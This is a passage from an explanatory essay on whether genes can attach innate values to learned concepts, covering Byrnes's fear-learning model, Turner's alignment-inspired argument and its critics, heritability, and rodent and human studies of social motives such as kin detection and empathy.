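Byrnes accepts that the predictor would learn something about the bike, but thinks the effect would usually be too weak to notice. The bike, the basement and the lighting would each become slight evidence of danger. They would add up if the person saw the same bike in the same basement again, but a different bike in a gym would have little effect. If spiders jumped out of five exercise bikes in five different places, the fear of bikes would become obvious. If nothing happened the next few times the person saw a bike, the fear would probably fade.

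The learning rule behaves similarly. Suppose the bike and the basement each get a fifth as much attention as the spider, so their inputs are 0.2 and their weights rise to 1. Seeing both again with full attention produces an output of 2, while seeing a different bike somewhere else produces 1. A second spider on another bike raises the bike's weight to about 1.5. If the person instead looks closely at a bike and nothing happens, its weight falls from 1 to 0.5.

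Han and colleagues' mice came to fear the place as well as the tone. They froze when they returned to the box where they had seen the looming discs, whether or not the tone had come with the discs. One or two pairings of tone and discs were not enough to make mice fear the tone. These results fit Byrnes's reply, but Han and colleagues did not measure attention, so the results do not test his explanation of why some things become more frightening than others. *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity in the superficial SC* reports brain imaging evidence that attention strengthens the response to approaching objects in the human colliculus, parabigeminal nucleus and amygdala. This supports Byrnes only indirectly, because it shows that attention affects how the brain detects a threat, while his explanation requires the detector to direct attention and attention to determine what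 the brain learns.

### What the amygdala does

There is good evidence that the amygdala is important for both innate and learned fear. In monkeys, the part of the thalamus that corresponds to the relay in mice is the pulvinar. Many neurons in the monkey amygdala and pulvinar respond to pictures of snakes, according to *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys*. But many also respond to faces, so a response to a snake does not necessarily signal danger.

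More specifically, Byrnes proposes that the learned predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala and two other forebrain regions, the septum and the nucleus accumbens. He thinks the teaching signal probably reaches them as dopamine. He is very confident that crude detectors and learned predictors exist, less confident about the role of attention, and presents the exact locations as guesses.

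Byrnes holds that the amygdala learns from scratch. This is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' finding that mice need the amygdala to freeze the first time they see a looming disc. Genes may set some of the amygdala's connections to a useful strength before any learning, or freezing may require an active amygdala even if it doesn't identify the threat.

The other finding concerns the teaching signal, which Byrnes says comes from the hypothalamus or brainstem. Han and colleagues found that learning from the looming disc, but not from electric shocks, also required a pathway from the posterior insula, a region of the cortex, to the parabrachial nucleus. If the cortex also learns from scratch, it is unclear how it could supply an inherited teaching signal. The colliculus connects to the same parabrachial cells and might first train the insula to recognise looming shapes. Testing mice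 soon after their eyes open could show whether the insula responds to the disc before it has had much chance to learn.

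## Whether genes can refer to learned concepts

Byrnes's learned predictor can make the word "spider" frightening because a crude detector for small, skittering shapes starts the learning. But people also fear death and resent being cheated, and it is hard to name a shape, sound or smell common to all deaths, let alone all cheating. Most of the debate over whether genes could attach a value to such a concept has been among AI researchers, who face a similar problem with the systems they build.

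### Turner's argument

Alex Turner works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In 2022 he argued that genes cannot make people afraid of death by detecting the thought of death:

1. People learn concepts such as death and family. These concepts probably form in the cortex, whose detailed connections probably start out random.
2. The concepts therefore form at no predictable neural address. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
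3. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise.
4. Genes therefore cannot directly make the thought of death frightening, or the thought of family rewarding.

Turner accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, including its concepts. He claims only that genes cannot specify a detector for a particular learned concept. He thinks this follows simply if the cortex learns from scratch, but could hold even if more of the cortex is innate.

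He compares the genome's position to that of someone designing an AI system to value trees. The designer might try to write a utility function that counts the trees the system believes exist. The trained system will probably have something like a concept of a tree, but the designer has to write the function before training, when the concept does not yet exist and nobody can tell which connections will encode it.

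By the same reasoning, Turner infers that genes cannot specify circuits that detect whether a person is thinking about family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or considering manipulating their own reward signals. Nor can genes specify circuits that detect whether someone else has higher status or is running a scam, or whether a situation is real or fictional. He infers the same about the triggers for the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it, and the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. He also doubts that genes contain a routine for updating values when a person's picture of the world changes, although people still love their dogs after learning that animals consist of cells.

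Turner makes an exception for simple sensory patterns. The cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain form in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces and connect that detector to reward.

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true. Evolution may have found a way for genes to locate learned concepts inside a network, and AI designers could find one too. Evolution may have found a way that designers cannot copy. Or genes may be unable to refer to most of the concepts that interest us, which is Turner's own view. If he is right, human values must come from fairly simple inherited circuits and a great deal of learning, and AI designers might be able to imitate the process.

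Turner first put the chance that genes refer to several such concepts at under 4%. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised it to about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's objection to calling behaviour innate. These estimates are personal judgements, and Lehrman's objection is a weak reason for the last change, because the way a chick's pecking develops inside the egg has little bearing on whether genes could refer to a concept that the brain has learned.

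### A fixed place in the brain

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same puzzle on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found it easy to see how genes could make people want food that smells good, because development can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But people also want others to think well of them, and no sensor detects social standing. A large part of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He felt strongly that the desire is innate, but he knew of no good hypothesis for how genes could produce it.

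He thinks it is innate mainly because people care about their standing so reliably, even when they have unusual mental conditions or emotional problems. But a value can be reliable without being hardwired. Nearly every child depends on other people for food and protection, and so has the chance to learn that approval matters.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the brainstem might supply a directive to mate with someone successful, while the cortex learns what success currently means. This doesn't solve the puzzle, because the brainstem would still need some way to detect which activity in the cortex represents success.

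Sutskever proposed, and then rejected, the solution that genes might attach value to activity at a particular location in the cortex, whatever the neurons there had learned. Neurons in the cortex communicate mostly with their neighbours, so neurons that work on the same task, such as speech, form a region. These regions lie in roughly the same places in most people. If genes could use these locations, step 2 of Turner's argument would be false, because learned concepts would have predictable locations.

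Patel pointed out that in people born blind, other senses take over the part of the cortex that normally handles vision. He would be surprised if this stopped them from wanting to be liked. Turner had used similar evidence in 2022. If a genetic rule identified the concept of a person by its usual position in the brain, it would pick out the wrong place in someone born blind, who would then lose whatever that rule contributed to caring about others. Sutskever thought children who have had half of their brain removed provided even stronger evidence. The regions normally found in the missing half develop in the remaining half, so their locations cannot be fixed.

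Neither case is conclusive. Blindness mainly affects the visual cortex, so a rule that relied on another region might still work. A rule that marked matching places in both halves of the brain might survive the loss of one half. Neither Turner nor Sutskever offers measurements of how much these people care about others.

A more serious problem is that only some of the neurons in a region of cortex represent any one concept. Byrnes allows that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the cortex, perhaps even to within a millimetre. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons, and the ones that come to represent death will differ between people. Some cultures may have two concepts of death, and young children have none. If genes made activity anywhere in that region frightening, people would also fear whatever else its neurons represent.

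Another critic tried to show that learned concepts could still have predictable addresses in the brain, starting from simple concepts. Genes can roughly determine where the brain will represent "something hot is touching my elbow". People also largely agree on how closely concepts are related, as players of the word-association game Codenames discover. If the distances between concepts are the same in every brain, the positions of a few simple concepts will determine the positions of all the rest.

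On a flat sheet, a concept's position can be worked out from its distances to three others. If three simple concepts are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), a concept that is 5 units from the first, 8.1 from the second and 6.7 from the third must be at (3, 4). But the brain cannot arrange all its concepts so that physical distance matches difference in meaning. The cortex is a folded sheet, and no more than three points on a flat sheet can all be equally far from each other, whereas dozens of concepts could be equally unrelated.

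Turner thinks the evidence from people born blind also rules out this proposal. The critic replied that a brain's physical layout might change without affecting how it represents a person or how an inherited process finds that representation. This is possible, but the process would then have to find the representation by something other than its physical position, such as which neurons are active at the same time.

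### Finding a concept by its examples

Another critic agreed that learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain but rejected step 3, the claim that genes therefore cannot build a detector for them. Suppose the genome could store a few pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, some mechanism could find the neuron that responded most strongly to them and connect it to reward. The critic was suggesting only that genes might identify a concept by what activates it, not that they store actual pictures.

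A few examples could be enough to identify the neurons that represent trees. Suppose that any neuron unrelated to trees has a one in ten chance of responding to each picture of a tree. Its chance of responding to ten pictures is one in 10¹⁰, so about ten of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would respond to them all by accident. With twelve pictures, the expected number falls to 0.1. Neurons that represent leaves or the colour green are a bigger problem, because most of the pictures would include green leaves. Ruling them out would take other examples, such as a lawn without trees.

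The critic applied the same idea to death. Genes might pick out whichever concept best fits a few conditions: it follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Two people's concepts might differ on whether they include ghosts, but both people would expect a dead lion to be harmless, which is what mattered to their ancestors. Since the conditions fit only roughly, people could still disagree about cases their ancestors never faced.

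Turner replied that many of these conditions depend on learned concepts too. If genes cannot refer to "death", they probably cannot refer to "unable to do anything" either. A supporter of Turner's added that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad, and that the dead person is not just asleep or far away. If the fear were hardwired, it should appear as soon as a child understands what death is. The supporter also argued that people may fear death because it would prevent everything else they want. For example, the supporter would hate to have an arm turn into a balloon animal, even though natural selection never had to produce that specific aversion. The critic conceded that the fear of death could come from other fears, but still thought that genes might refer to some of those.

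Genes do not have to store examples of a concept if the world provides them. Real spiders provide the examples for Byrnes's learned predictor, and a real hen provides them for a chick in proxy matching. Turner accepts that inherited circuits can guide learning like this, but he does not count imprinting as a case of genes referring to a hidden concept, because the chick's mother is visible from the start. He looks for a similar cue for "someone is cheating me" but does not find one.

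Whether genes can refer to "family" therefore depends partly on what counts as referring. One suggestion was that genes could build a face detector and a rule for storing the faces an infant sees most. Another was that the rule could store the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. Turner agrees that genes could do such things but doubts that this would locate the learned concept of family. The rule based on familiar faces would make an adopted child attached to its adoptive parents, which does happen. In this respect it fits human behaviour better than a perfect detector of genetic relatives would.

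### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, argued that Turner had overlooked how much control machinery existed before the cortex evolved. Even organisms without neurons look for food and avoid danger. Ancestral animals already regulated such behaviour through hormones and other bodily signals, so genes did not have to locate goals inside the newer parts of the brain. Those parts could receive these signals and learn to predict them. Any concept that helped predict them would become connected to the older machinery as it formed.

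Kulveit gives the example that imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to activate the body's fear responses. On this view, genes don't need to encode where the concept is. Kulveit accepts that people learn the concept but denies that step 4 follows from step 3, arguing that genes can attach value to a concept without building a circuit to detect it.

The salt experiments support this for at least one bodily need. A sodium shortage made the salt lever attractive to rats, although no gene specified which neurons represented the lever.

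It is less clear how the account applies to family or status. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older machinery, but he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. He also did not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. Imagining an armed stranger does not settle this, because anyone who imagines one has already learned what weapons can do. A bodily signal can train a concept only if something triggers the signal while the relevant thing is happening. In an attack, the trigger could be pain or a loud noise. For Kulveit's account to cover social standing, something must also trigger a bodily signal when a person loses other people's respect.

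### Why some concepts might have to be innate

Turner reasons that genes cannot specify most values because they cannot specify most concepts. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue instead that genes must specify some values, so they must also specify some concepts.

One argument starts from the philosopher David Hume's point that facts do not imply what ought to be. An animal cannot learn what to value from what it sees and hears alone. An infant may be something to care for, something to eat, a home for a parasite or an obstacle, depending on which animal encounters it. An animal could learn every fact about the infant without learning which of these attitudes to take. Its brain must therefore start with some values, from which it can learn others.

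To prefer being far from snakes, an animal has to be able to recognise them. Tooby and colleagues argue that natural selection must therefore have built a way to recognise snake-like things, which they count as a concept of a snake, however sketchy. Similarly, they argue that jealousy requires a concept of a sexual rival, and that sexual desire requires ways to tell male from female and mature from immature. They would therefore deny step 1 of Turner's argument for some concepts, because in their view people do not have to learn those concepts from scratch. One of Turner's critics likewise proposed that people inherit a coarse model of the world, including concepts such as "other humans", and refine it through learning.

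Turner has no reason to dispute the claim that animals must start with some values, because he accepts that genes can make sensory patterns rewarding. Whether genes can also refer to concepts depends on what counts as a concept. Tooby and colleagues expect natural selection to use the simplest cue that works, which they call a "minimal sufficient specification". A single cue that distinguishes males from females might be enough at first, and experience could then build a much richer concept around it. The head and neck that attract a newly hatched chick would be a cue of this kind. Turner would probably classify such cues as simple sensory patterns, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

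Tooby and colleagues also use "innate" differently from Turner. They call a trait innate if it develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments, even if experience contributes to it. If every normal child learns what death is, the concept could be innate in their sense and still be inaccessible to genes in Turner's sense. It would not be hardwired as defined here, because children would learn it from examples.

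Researchers still disagree about whether genes can refer to concepts that have no obvious cue. Tooby and colleagues argue that animals cannot reliably hit a narrow target unless something specifies it. Their examples of inherited values include preferring social approval to disapproval, and punishing free riders, who benefit from a group's efforts without contributing. But a reliable outcome shows only that genes and a normal environment together specify the target. For example, a chick reliably becomes attached to its mother partly because she is the large moving thing it sees most.

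Looking only at successful behaviour can also make genes seem more capable than they are. Turner imagines an underwater current that is dangerous to frogs. Adult frogs learn to recognise the danger, but the current gives off no sign that an inherited circuit could detect, so natural selection may never produce an innate aversion to it. A biologist who studied the frogs' many useful aversions might not notice that this one was missing.

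Tooby and colleagues argue that there must be many inherited values because different kinds of choice need different standards. Flavour helps an animal choose food, for example, but not friends. They also argue that the brain must convert these values into amounts on a single scale, because an animal often has to choose between them. Someone might have to weigh their fear of a python against the need to pull their child from its coils. This is close to saying that the brain contains a utility function, but having to choose does not guarantee that an animal's choices are consistent. The imaginary rat with three sugar levers always made a choice, yet no set of numbers could represent its choices.

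### What heritability measures

Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope made the argument part of a broader theory in which human values develop from crude inherited rewards. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the theory was too close to a "blank slate" view, because differences in human values are partly heritable. He cited a 2015 review of twin research, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 0.49. He put the heritability of political values at about 0.4, and gave evidence that food preferences, religiosity and moral intuitions are heritable too.

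Miller also argues that genes wouldn't have to find a concept in a finished brain, just as they don't have to find the fingers in a finished hand. Mutations change how the body develops, and natural selection favours the changes that work. This explains well how a fear of death could spread, but Turner is asking how it would develop in each person. Unlike a blink reflex, a fear of death in the abstract isn't present at birth, so genes would have to produce it through a process that includes learning.

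The disagreement is partly about what "fear of death" means. Miller counts the backward-facing eyes of jumping spiders as encoding it, because they help the spiders detect predators. Many animals inherit such defences, but a spider does not need a concept of death to use its eyes.

Heritability is a ratio for a particular population:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

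Researchers can roughly estimate a trait's heritability by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar environments, doubling the difference between their correlations for the trait gives the heritability. For example, if political views have a correlation of 0.6 in identical twins and 0.4 in fraternal twins, the heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4.

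Heritability depends on how much the environment varies, as well as on genes, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that genes determine 40% of anyone's politics. Suppose that genetic differences account for 40 units of the variance in height, and differences in nutrition and other conditions account for 60. The heritability is then 0.4. If better nutrition for poor children reduces the environmental variance to 20, the heritability rises to 40/60, or about 0.67, even though nobody's genes have changed.

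A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have a heritability close to zero. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people with fewer lost one through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation. The same could be true of a hardwired value. If everyone inherited the same liking for sweetness, genetic differences would explain none of the variation in how much people liked it.

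Conversely, a trait can be heritable even if no gene refers to it. Playing basketball is probably heritable because height is. Miller's own list of heritable traits includes voter turnout and biases in financial investment. Elections and stock markets are too recent for natural selection to have given people a specific inherited value for either, so genes must affect these traits through something more general.

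Turner suggests that genes could affect values by changing the settings of the learning process, such as how neurons in a region of the cortex first connect. He compares this to mathematical ability, which seems heritable although natural selection probably had little reason to favour it directly. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values, so he and Turner do not see heritability itself as a problem for their theory.

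Byrnes emphasises differences in inherited rewards. A person who finds company especially rewarding may come to like different places, jobs and ideas from someone who finds it tiring. He guesses that describing the inherited reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

Miller argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience. Yet the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Byrnes replies that inherited rewards can change as a person matures, as sexual desire does at puberty, and that people need time to discover what suits them. A child whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing might not adopt those politics until hearing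 the arguments for them. Byrnes does not know what kind of reward would make those politics appealing.

Miller also cites evidence that genetic differences affect the structure of the cortex. Evidence that genes affect its large-scale structure is compatible with Turner's and Byrnes's view, because they claim only that the fine details of its connections start out random. Byrnes thinks that genes determine most of the long-distance wiring between areas, much as engineers decide how the layers of an artificial network connect before training sets the strengths of individual connections. To refute Turner, the evidence would have to show that genes can also predict or find the neurons that represent a particular learned concept.

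A gene with a very specific effect might provide indirect evidence that genes can refer to learned concepts. One participant in the debate suggested looking for a gene that changes how people think about seeking power and has no other observable effect. Finding one would suggest that genes can precisely control a value attached to a learned concept, however indirectly. But Miller notes that most heritable human traits depend on many genes with small effects, and that each gene affects many traits. We would expect this if genes adjust general rewards and learning settings. A finger also depends on thousands of genes and other stretches of DNA, yet it is still a specific inherited structure, so the pattern only slightly supports Turner's view.

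## Social standing and care for others

Sutskever could see how genes might make a smell rewarding, but not how they could make people want others to think well of them, because no sensor detects social standing. Some simpler social motives do depend on signals that sensors can detect. Researchers have traced neural circuits in mice for seeking company and for mating, and both rely heavily on touch.

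### Why isolated mice seek company

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. When the sisters met again, they interacted more than mice that had stayed together, and they interacted most after the longest separations. An hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. The need for company therefore grows with deprivation and fades once the mouse satisfies it, much like hunger.

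In part of the hypothalamus, Liu and colleagues found neurons that were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent as soon as its companion returned. Other neurons nearby did the reverse. The researchers then used light to switch these "isolation neurons" and "reunion neurons" on or off:

| Manipulation | Contact with other mice | Choice of chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation neurons on, in mice with company | Increased | Avoided the chamber with the light |
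| Isolation neurons off, after isolation | Decreased | — |
| Reunion neurons on, after isolation | Decreased | Preferred the chamber with the light |
| Reunion neurons off, during reunion | No increase | — |

As with sweet and bitter tastes, the mice's choice of chamber is the best evidence of value. It suggests that the signal for being alone is unpleasant and the signal for company is rewarding. Reunion also released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The result in the last row is harder to explain, because silencing a signal of satisfaction should have made the mice seek more contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the reunion neurons, or that something else also satisfies the need.

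Researchers tested one sense at a time to find out how a mouse detects that it is alone. Blind mice sought company as much as sighted ones. Mice on either side of a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, but after three days they were as eager for contact as mice that had lived alone. These results pointed to touch. Isolated mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one, while mice with company showed no preference. After 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, isolated mice spent less time with their companion at the next reunion, an effect the bare tunnel did not have. Soft cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

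Gentle touch is therefore a proxy for company, and cloth can partly satisfy the need for company, much as saccharin can reward a hungry rat. But touch can't be the whole explanation, because a second strain of mice also sought more contact after isolation but had no preference for cloth. The neurons responded more strongly to a reunion than to meeting an unfamiliar female, so what a mouse has learned about its companions probably matters too.

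The isolation and reunion neurons mostly belong to recognisable cell types, and genes could connect these types to touch and reward. However, all the mice had lived with their sisters before the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a mouse that had always lived alone would find company rewarding.

### How touch leads to mating

A male mouse needs to respond differently to touching a female and touching a wall. Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025), in *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, looked for where the brain combines touch with sexual drive. They activated neurons in the hypothalamus that produce the drive. Males then sang and tried to mount whatever they touched, including other males, a ball and a toy mouse. They did so in the dark too, but not when the experimenters had trimmed their whiskers and numbed their faces. If the activation ended before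 the male made contact, he didn't mount.

The researchers recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions while they activated the drive, touched the mouse with an object, or did both. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40% of the neurons fired significantly more for the combination than for either signal alone, compared with 5 to 15% elsewhere. In most of these cells, the combined response was larger than the sum of the two separate responses. For example, if the drive alone raised a cell's firing by 2 spikes per second and touch alone by 4, both together would raise it by more than 6.

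Salay and colleagues then silenced the main group of these cells in seven males. The males sang to females and investigated them as usual, but only one mounted and none copulated. All seven control males mounted and copulated. Activating the cells as a male approached a female made mounting more likely, but it never made males mount objects. The cells also responded much less when a male touched a female just after ejaculating.

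This circuit doesn't need a detailed concept of a mate. The touch signal is fairly general, and the drive, which probably depends on female scent, makes the male treat what he touches as a mate. But Salay and colleagues measured mounting, not whether a male would learn something new for the chance to touch a female. Their results explain how an inherited drive can trigger an action at the right moment, but they don't show whether the contact itself is rewarding.

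### How people recognise their siblings

Natural selection can favour helping siblings, because they share many genes. It can also favour avoiding sex with them, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant. Both require some way to tell who is a sibling, and people can't observe genetic relatedness directly.

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain estimates relatedness from two cues. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was very probably a sibling. Only older siblings can use this cue, because younger ones weren't alive when their older siblings were newborns. The other cue is how many years two children live together. The brain would combine the cues into a "kinship index" for each familiar person, which would influence both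 willingness to help that person and aversion to sex with them.

They tested this with surveys of more than 600 people. One group reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Other participants rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, ranked how wrong incest between other people was, or did both.

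When the first cue was missing, as it always is for younger siblings, people who had lived with a sibling for longer were more willing to help and more averse to incest. When the first cue was present, willingness to help and aversion to incest were both high, regardless of how long the siblings had lived together. Among older siblings, the correlation between the first cue and help fell from 0.32 to 0.22 when the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and help fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for the first cue.

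Lieberman told Live Science that it takes about 14 or 15 years of living together to match the effect of the first cue. Suppose a person's index for someone else is 1 if they saw that person being cared for as a newborn, and otherwise is the number of years the two lived together divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1. If a boy is born when his sister is 12 and she leaves home at 18, her index for him is 1 because she saw him being cared for as a newborn. His index for her is only 6/15 = 0.4, even though their genetic relatedness is the same in both directions.

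Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, looked for the same pattern in how much siblings helped each other, using six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Without the first cue, the correlation between years together and help ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 in five samples and was 0.19 in Argentina, where the evidence was marginal. With the cue, it was near zero or negative in all six. One Californian sample is close in size to the 2007 sample and has the same average age, so it may not be an independent test. A father's presence when the sibling was born had no detectable effect, perhaps because paternity was less certain than maternity, but some of these comparisons involved very few people.

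Other studies are less consistent. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that living together matters more to sibling relations than genetic relatedness. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* did not find, in a small sample, the expected effect of years with an opposite-sex sibling on aversion to incest. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* suggests that living together in the first three years may matter most, while Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years together predicted the results better than the age at which siblings began living together.

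### When the sibling cues fail

Simple cues lead to predictable mistakes. Unrelated children who were raised together in groups on Israeli kibbutzim were less likely to marry each other as adults. In some Taiwanese families, parents adopted a baby girl who would later marry their son, and these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples. Some researchers dispute this evidence, and marriage records are only an indirect measure of attraction. But the kinship index would produce this pattern, because the children had lived together like siblings.

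Knowing that a sibling is not a genetic relative does not seem to remove the effect. Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together predicted help and sexual aversion even when people believed the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. However, Sznycer and colleagues found that people helped closer relatives more even after the analysis accounted for both cues, so knowledge of the family or other cues probably also matter.

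Lieberman and colleagues argue that the brain cannot learn which cues indicate relatedness, because it would first have to know who was related. This is a good argument against learning the cues by trial and error, but it doesn't rule out other forms of learning. For example, people may help those they grew up with because they have exchanged many favours, and older children may feel protective of a baby they helped to look after. Aversion to incest is harder to explain this way, especially since people's moral disapproval increased with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling but not with a same-sex one. But those two correlations came from only 47 and 30 people.

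The surveys also didn't ask whether people had watched their mother care for a baby sibling. The researchers inferred that someone had if they had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and were certain that the two of them had the same biological mother.

Even if the index is real, a child must already recognise its own mother to use the first cue, so that cue is not a simple sensory pattern. The child might first learn who she is, as a chick does, and an inherited circuit could then respond when she cares for a newborn. Lieberman and colleagues propose a circuit that monitors this cue but don't explain how it identifies either the mother or the care. Their results help explain which information influences these motives, but not how genes get access to it, which is Turner's question.

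### How the brain might read another person's feelings

Byrnes has proposed an answer to Turner's question for some social motives. The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026) gives the example of an insult. When someone insults you, some pattern of activity in your cortex represents that fact, and the pattern has to trigger an inherited reaction.

Suppose Anna sees her colleague Zoe, who looks stressed. In Byrnes's account, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

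1. **Anna's brain detects a person.** Inherited detectors in her brainstem respond to simple signs of other people, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a touch.
2. **The detectors switch on a flag.** Byrnes calls this signal "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species, and places it in the hypothalamus or brainstem. A learned predictor, like the one that makes the word "spider" frightening, can also switch it on when Anna merely thinks of Zoe.
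3. **Anna's attention turns away from her own body.** The cortex normally represents what her body is feeling. With that input briefly disconnected and her attention on Zoe, it represents the feeling that best fits Zoe, which is stress.
4. **A second predictor reads out the feeling.** This predictor has learned from Anna's own experience which patterns in the cortex accompany stress in her body. It now responds to the same pattern, and because the flag is on, her inherited circuits treat the stress as Zoe's.

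The genes only have to supply the detectors, the flag, and a teaching signal from Anna's own body, without specifying where her brain represents Zoe or stress. Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation", but Anna doesn't have to imagine Zoe's point of view or feel stressed herself.

The second predictor must learn only when Anna is attending to her own body. Otherwise it would learn that Zoe's stress doesn't predict stress in Anna, and the readout would fade. In the learning rule for spiders, suppose the connection from "stress" has a weight of 10 and the learning rate is 0.5. If Anna recognises Zoe's stress while her own body is calm, the teaching signal is 0 and the weight falls to 5, then to 2.5 after another such meeting. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain switches off this learning whenever attention turns away from the body.

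Inherited social motives can therefore respond directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. If Anna imagines that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, Anna's hypothalamus has no signal that corresponds to a saxophone. It does have signals for stress, pain and pleasure, because it regulates those states in Anna.

### Compassion, spite and the wish to be admired

Once the hypothalamus has a signal for another person's pleasure or displeasure, it can attach a reward to it. Byrnes adds two more signals. One represents whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and the other is bodily arousal, which represents how much is at stake in the encounter. A simple version of the rule is

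reward = stakes × friendship × the other person's pleasure

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. If Zoe's displeasure is −3 and the stakes are 2, Anna receives a reward of −6 if Zoe is her friend, so she has a reason to help. If Zoe is her enemy, the reward is +6, and Anna enjoys Zoe's misfortune. The same circuit thus produces both compassion and spite.

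Byrnes also uses this circuit to explain the wish to be admired. The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Anna, turns to face her or says "hey" to get her attention. The other person is usually thinking about Anna at those moments, so if they seem pleased, their pleasure is often about her. Over many encounters, Anna learns to value other people being pleased with her, as well as their pleasure in general.

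This would explain how one inherited circuit could make some people especially compassionate and others especially eager for approval. Someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to seek admiration. Byrnes suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may react readily to people nearby but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. This is a conjecture he hasn't tested.

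He used to think that people want admiration from those they admire. He now thinks that how much they want someone's admiration depends on how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's approval can be exciting even if the employee doesn't greatly admire the boss. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he extends the account to pride. People can get a small reward just by imagining how their friends would react to what they are wearing or saying, and he guesses that some do so thousands of times a day.

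One weakness in the step from compassion to admiration is that the circuit detects only that a friend is feeling something while attending to Anna, not whether the feeling is about her. It would reward her when a friend who greets her cheerfully is happy about a new job, and punish her when a friend looks miserable because of a headache. Learning could distinguish these cases from feelings about Anna if such feelings were a reliable enough part of what she detects, but Byrnes doesn't estimate how often they are.

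In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes doubts the simpler explanation that people learn to want admiration because admirers help them. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings no obvious benefit. He also says he would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. The desire also seems to be universal, yet some psychopaths appear to lack it.

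These observations make it unlikely that people want approval only because they calculate that it will bring them something else, but they don't rule out a learned desire for approval. A young child depends on its parents' goodwill many times a day, and the value it learns to place on approval could extend to people who will never help it. Similarly, a rat can find the click that precedes sugar rewarding before any sugar arrives. Byrnes's view would gain support if the wish for admiration persisted through a long period in which approval led to nothing else, because an ordinary learned value should weaken.

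### How confident Byrnes is

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He considers the detectors, the learned predictors, and the division between learning regions and inherited circuits "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the brief changes in attention and the readout of other people's feelings. He describes the circuits for compassion, spite and admiration as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

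Even the first of these judgements goes beyond the evidence, since Zador attributes more innate structure to the cortex and mice seem to need the amygdala for an untrained fear response. Each step also adds uncertainty. Byrnes gives no probabilities, but if each of four steps had an 80% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole account would have a 41% chance.

### Evidence from cell types, rodents and blind people

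In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who finds Byrnes's account promising, cites a 2023 map of mouse brain cell types by Fei Chen and colleagues. A disproportionate number of the types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if those regions contained many specific inherited rules while the cortex relied on a more general learning method. Another survey, described in *Reproductive function and behaviors*, found 70 cell types in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus alone. Some were active specifically during parenting, mating or aggression.

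A large number of cell types allows for many wiring rules. But these regions also control breathing, temperature, hormones and reflexes, all of which could require specialised cells. The cell types don't show how many of the rules concern reward, let alone whether any concern other people's feelings.

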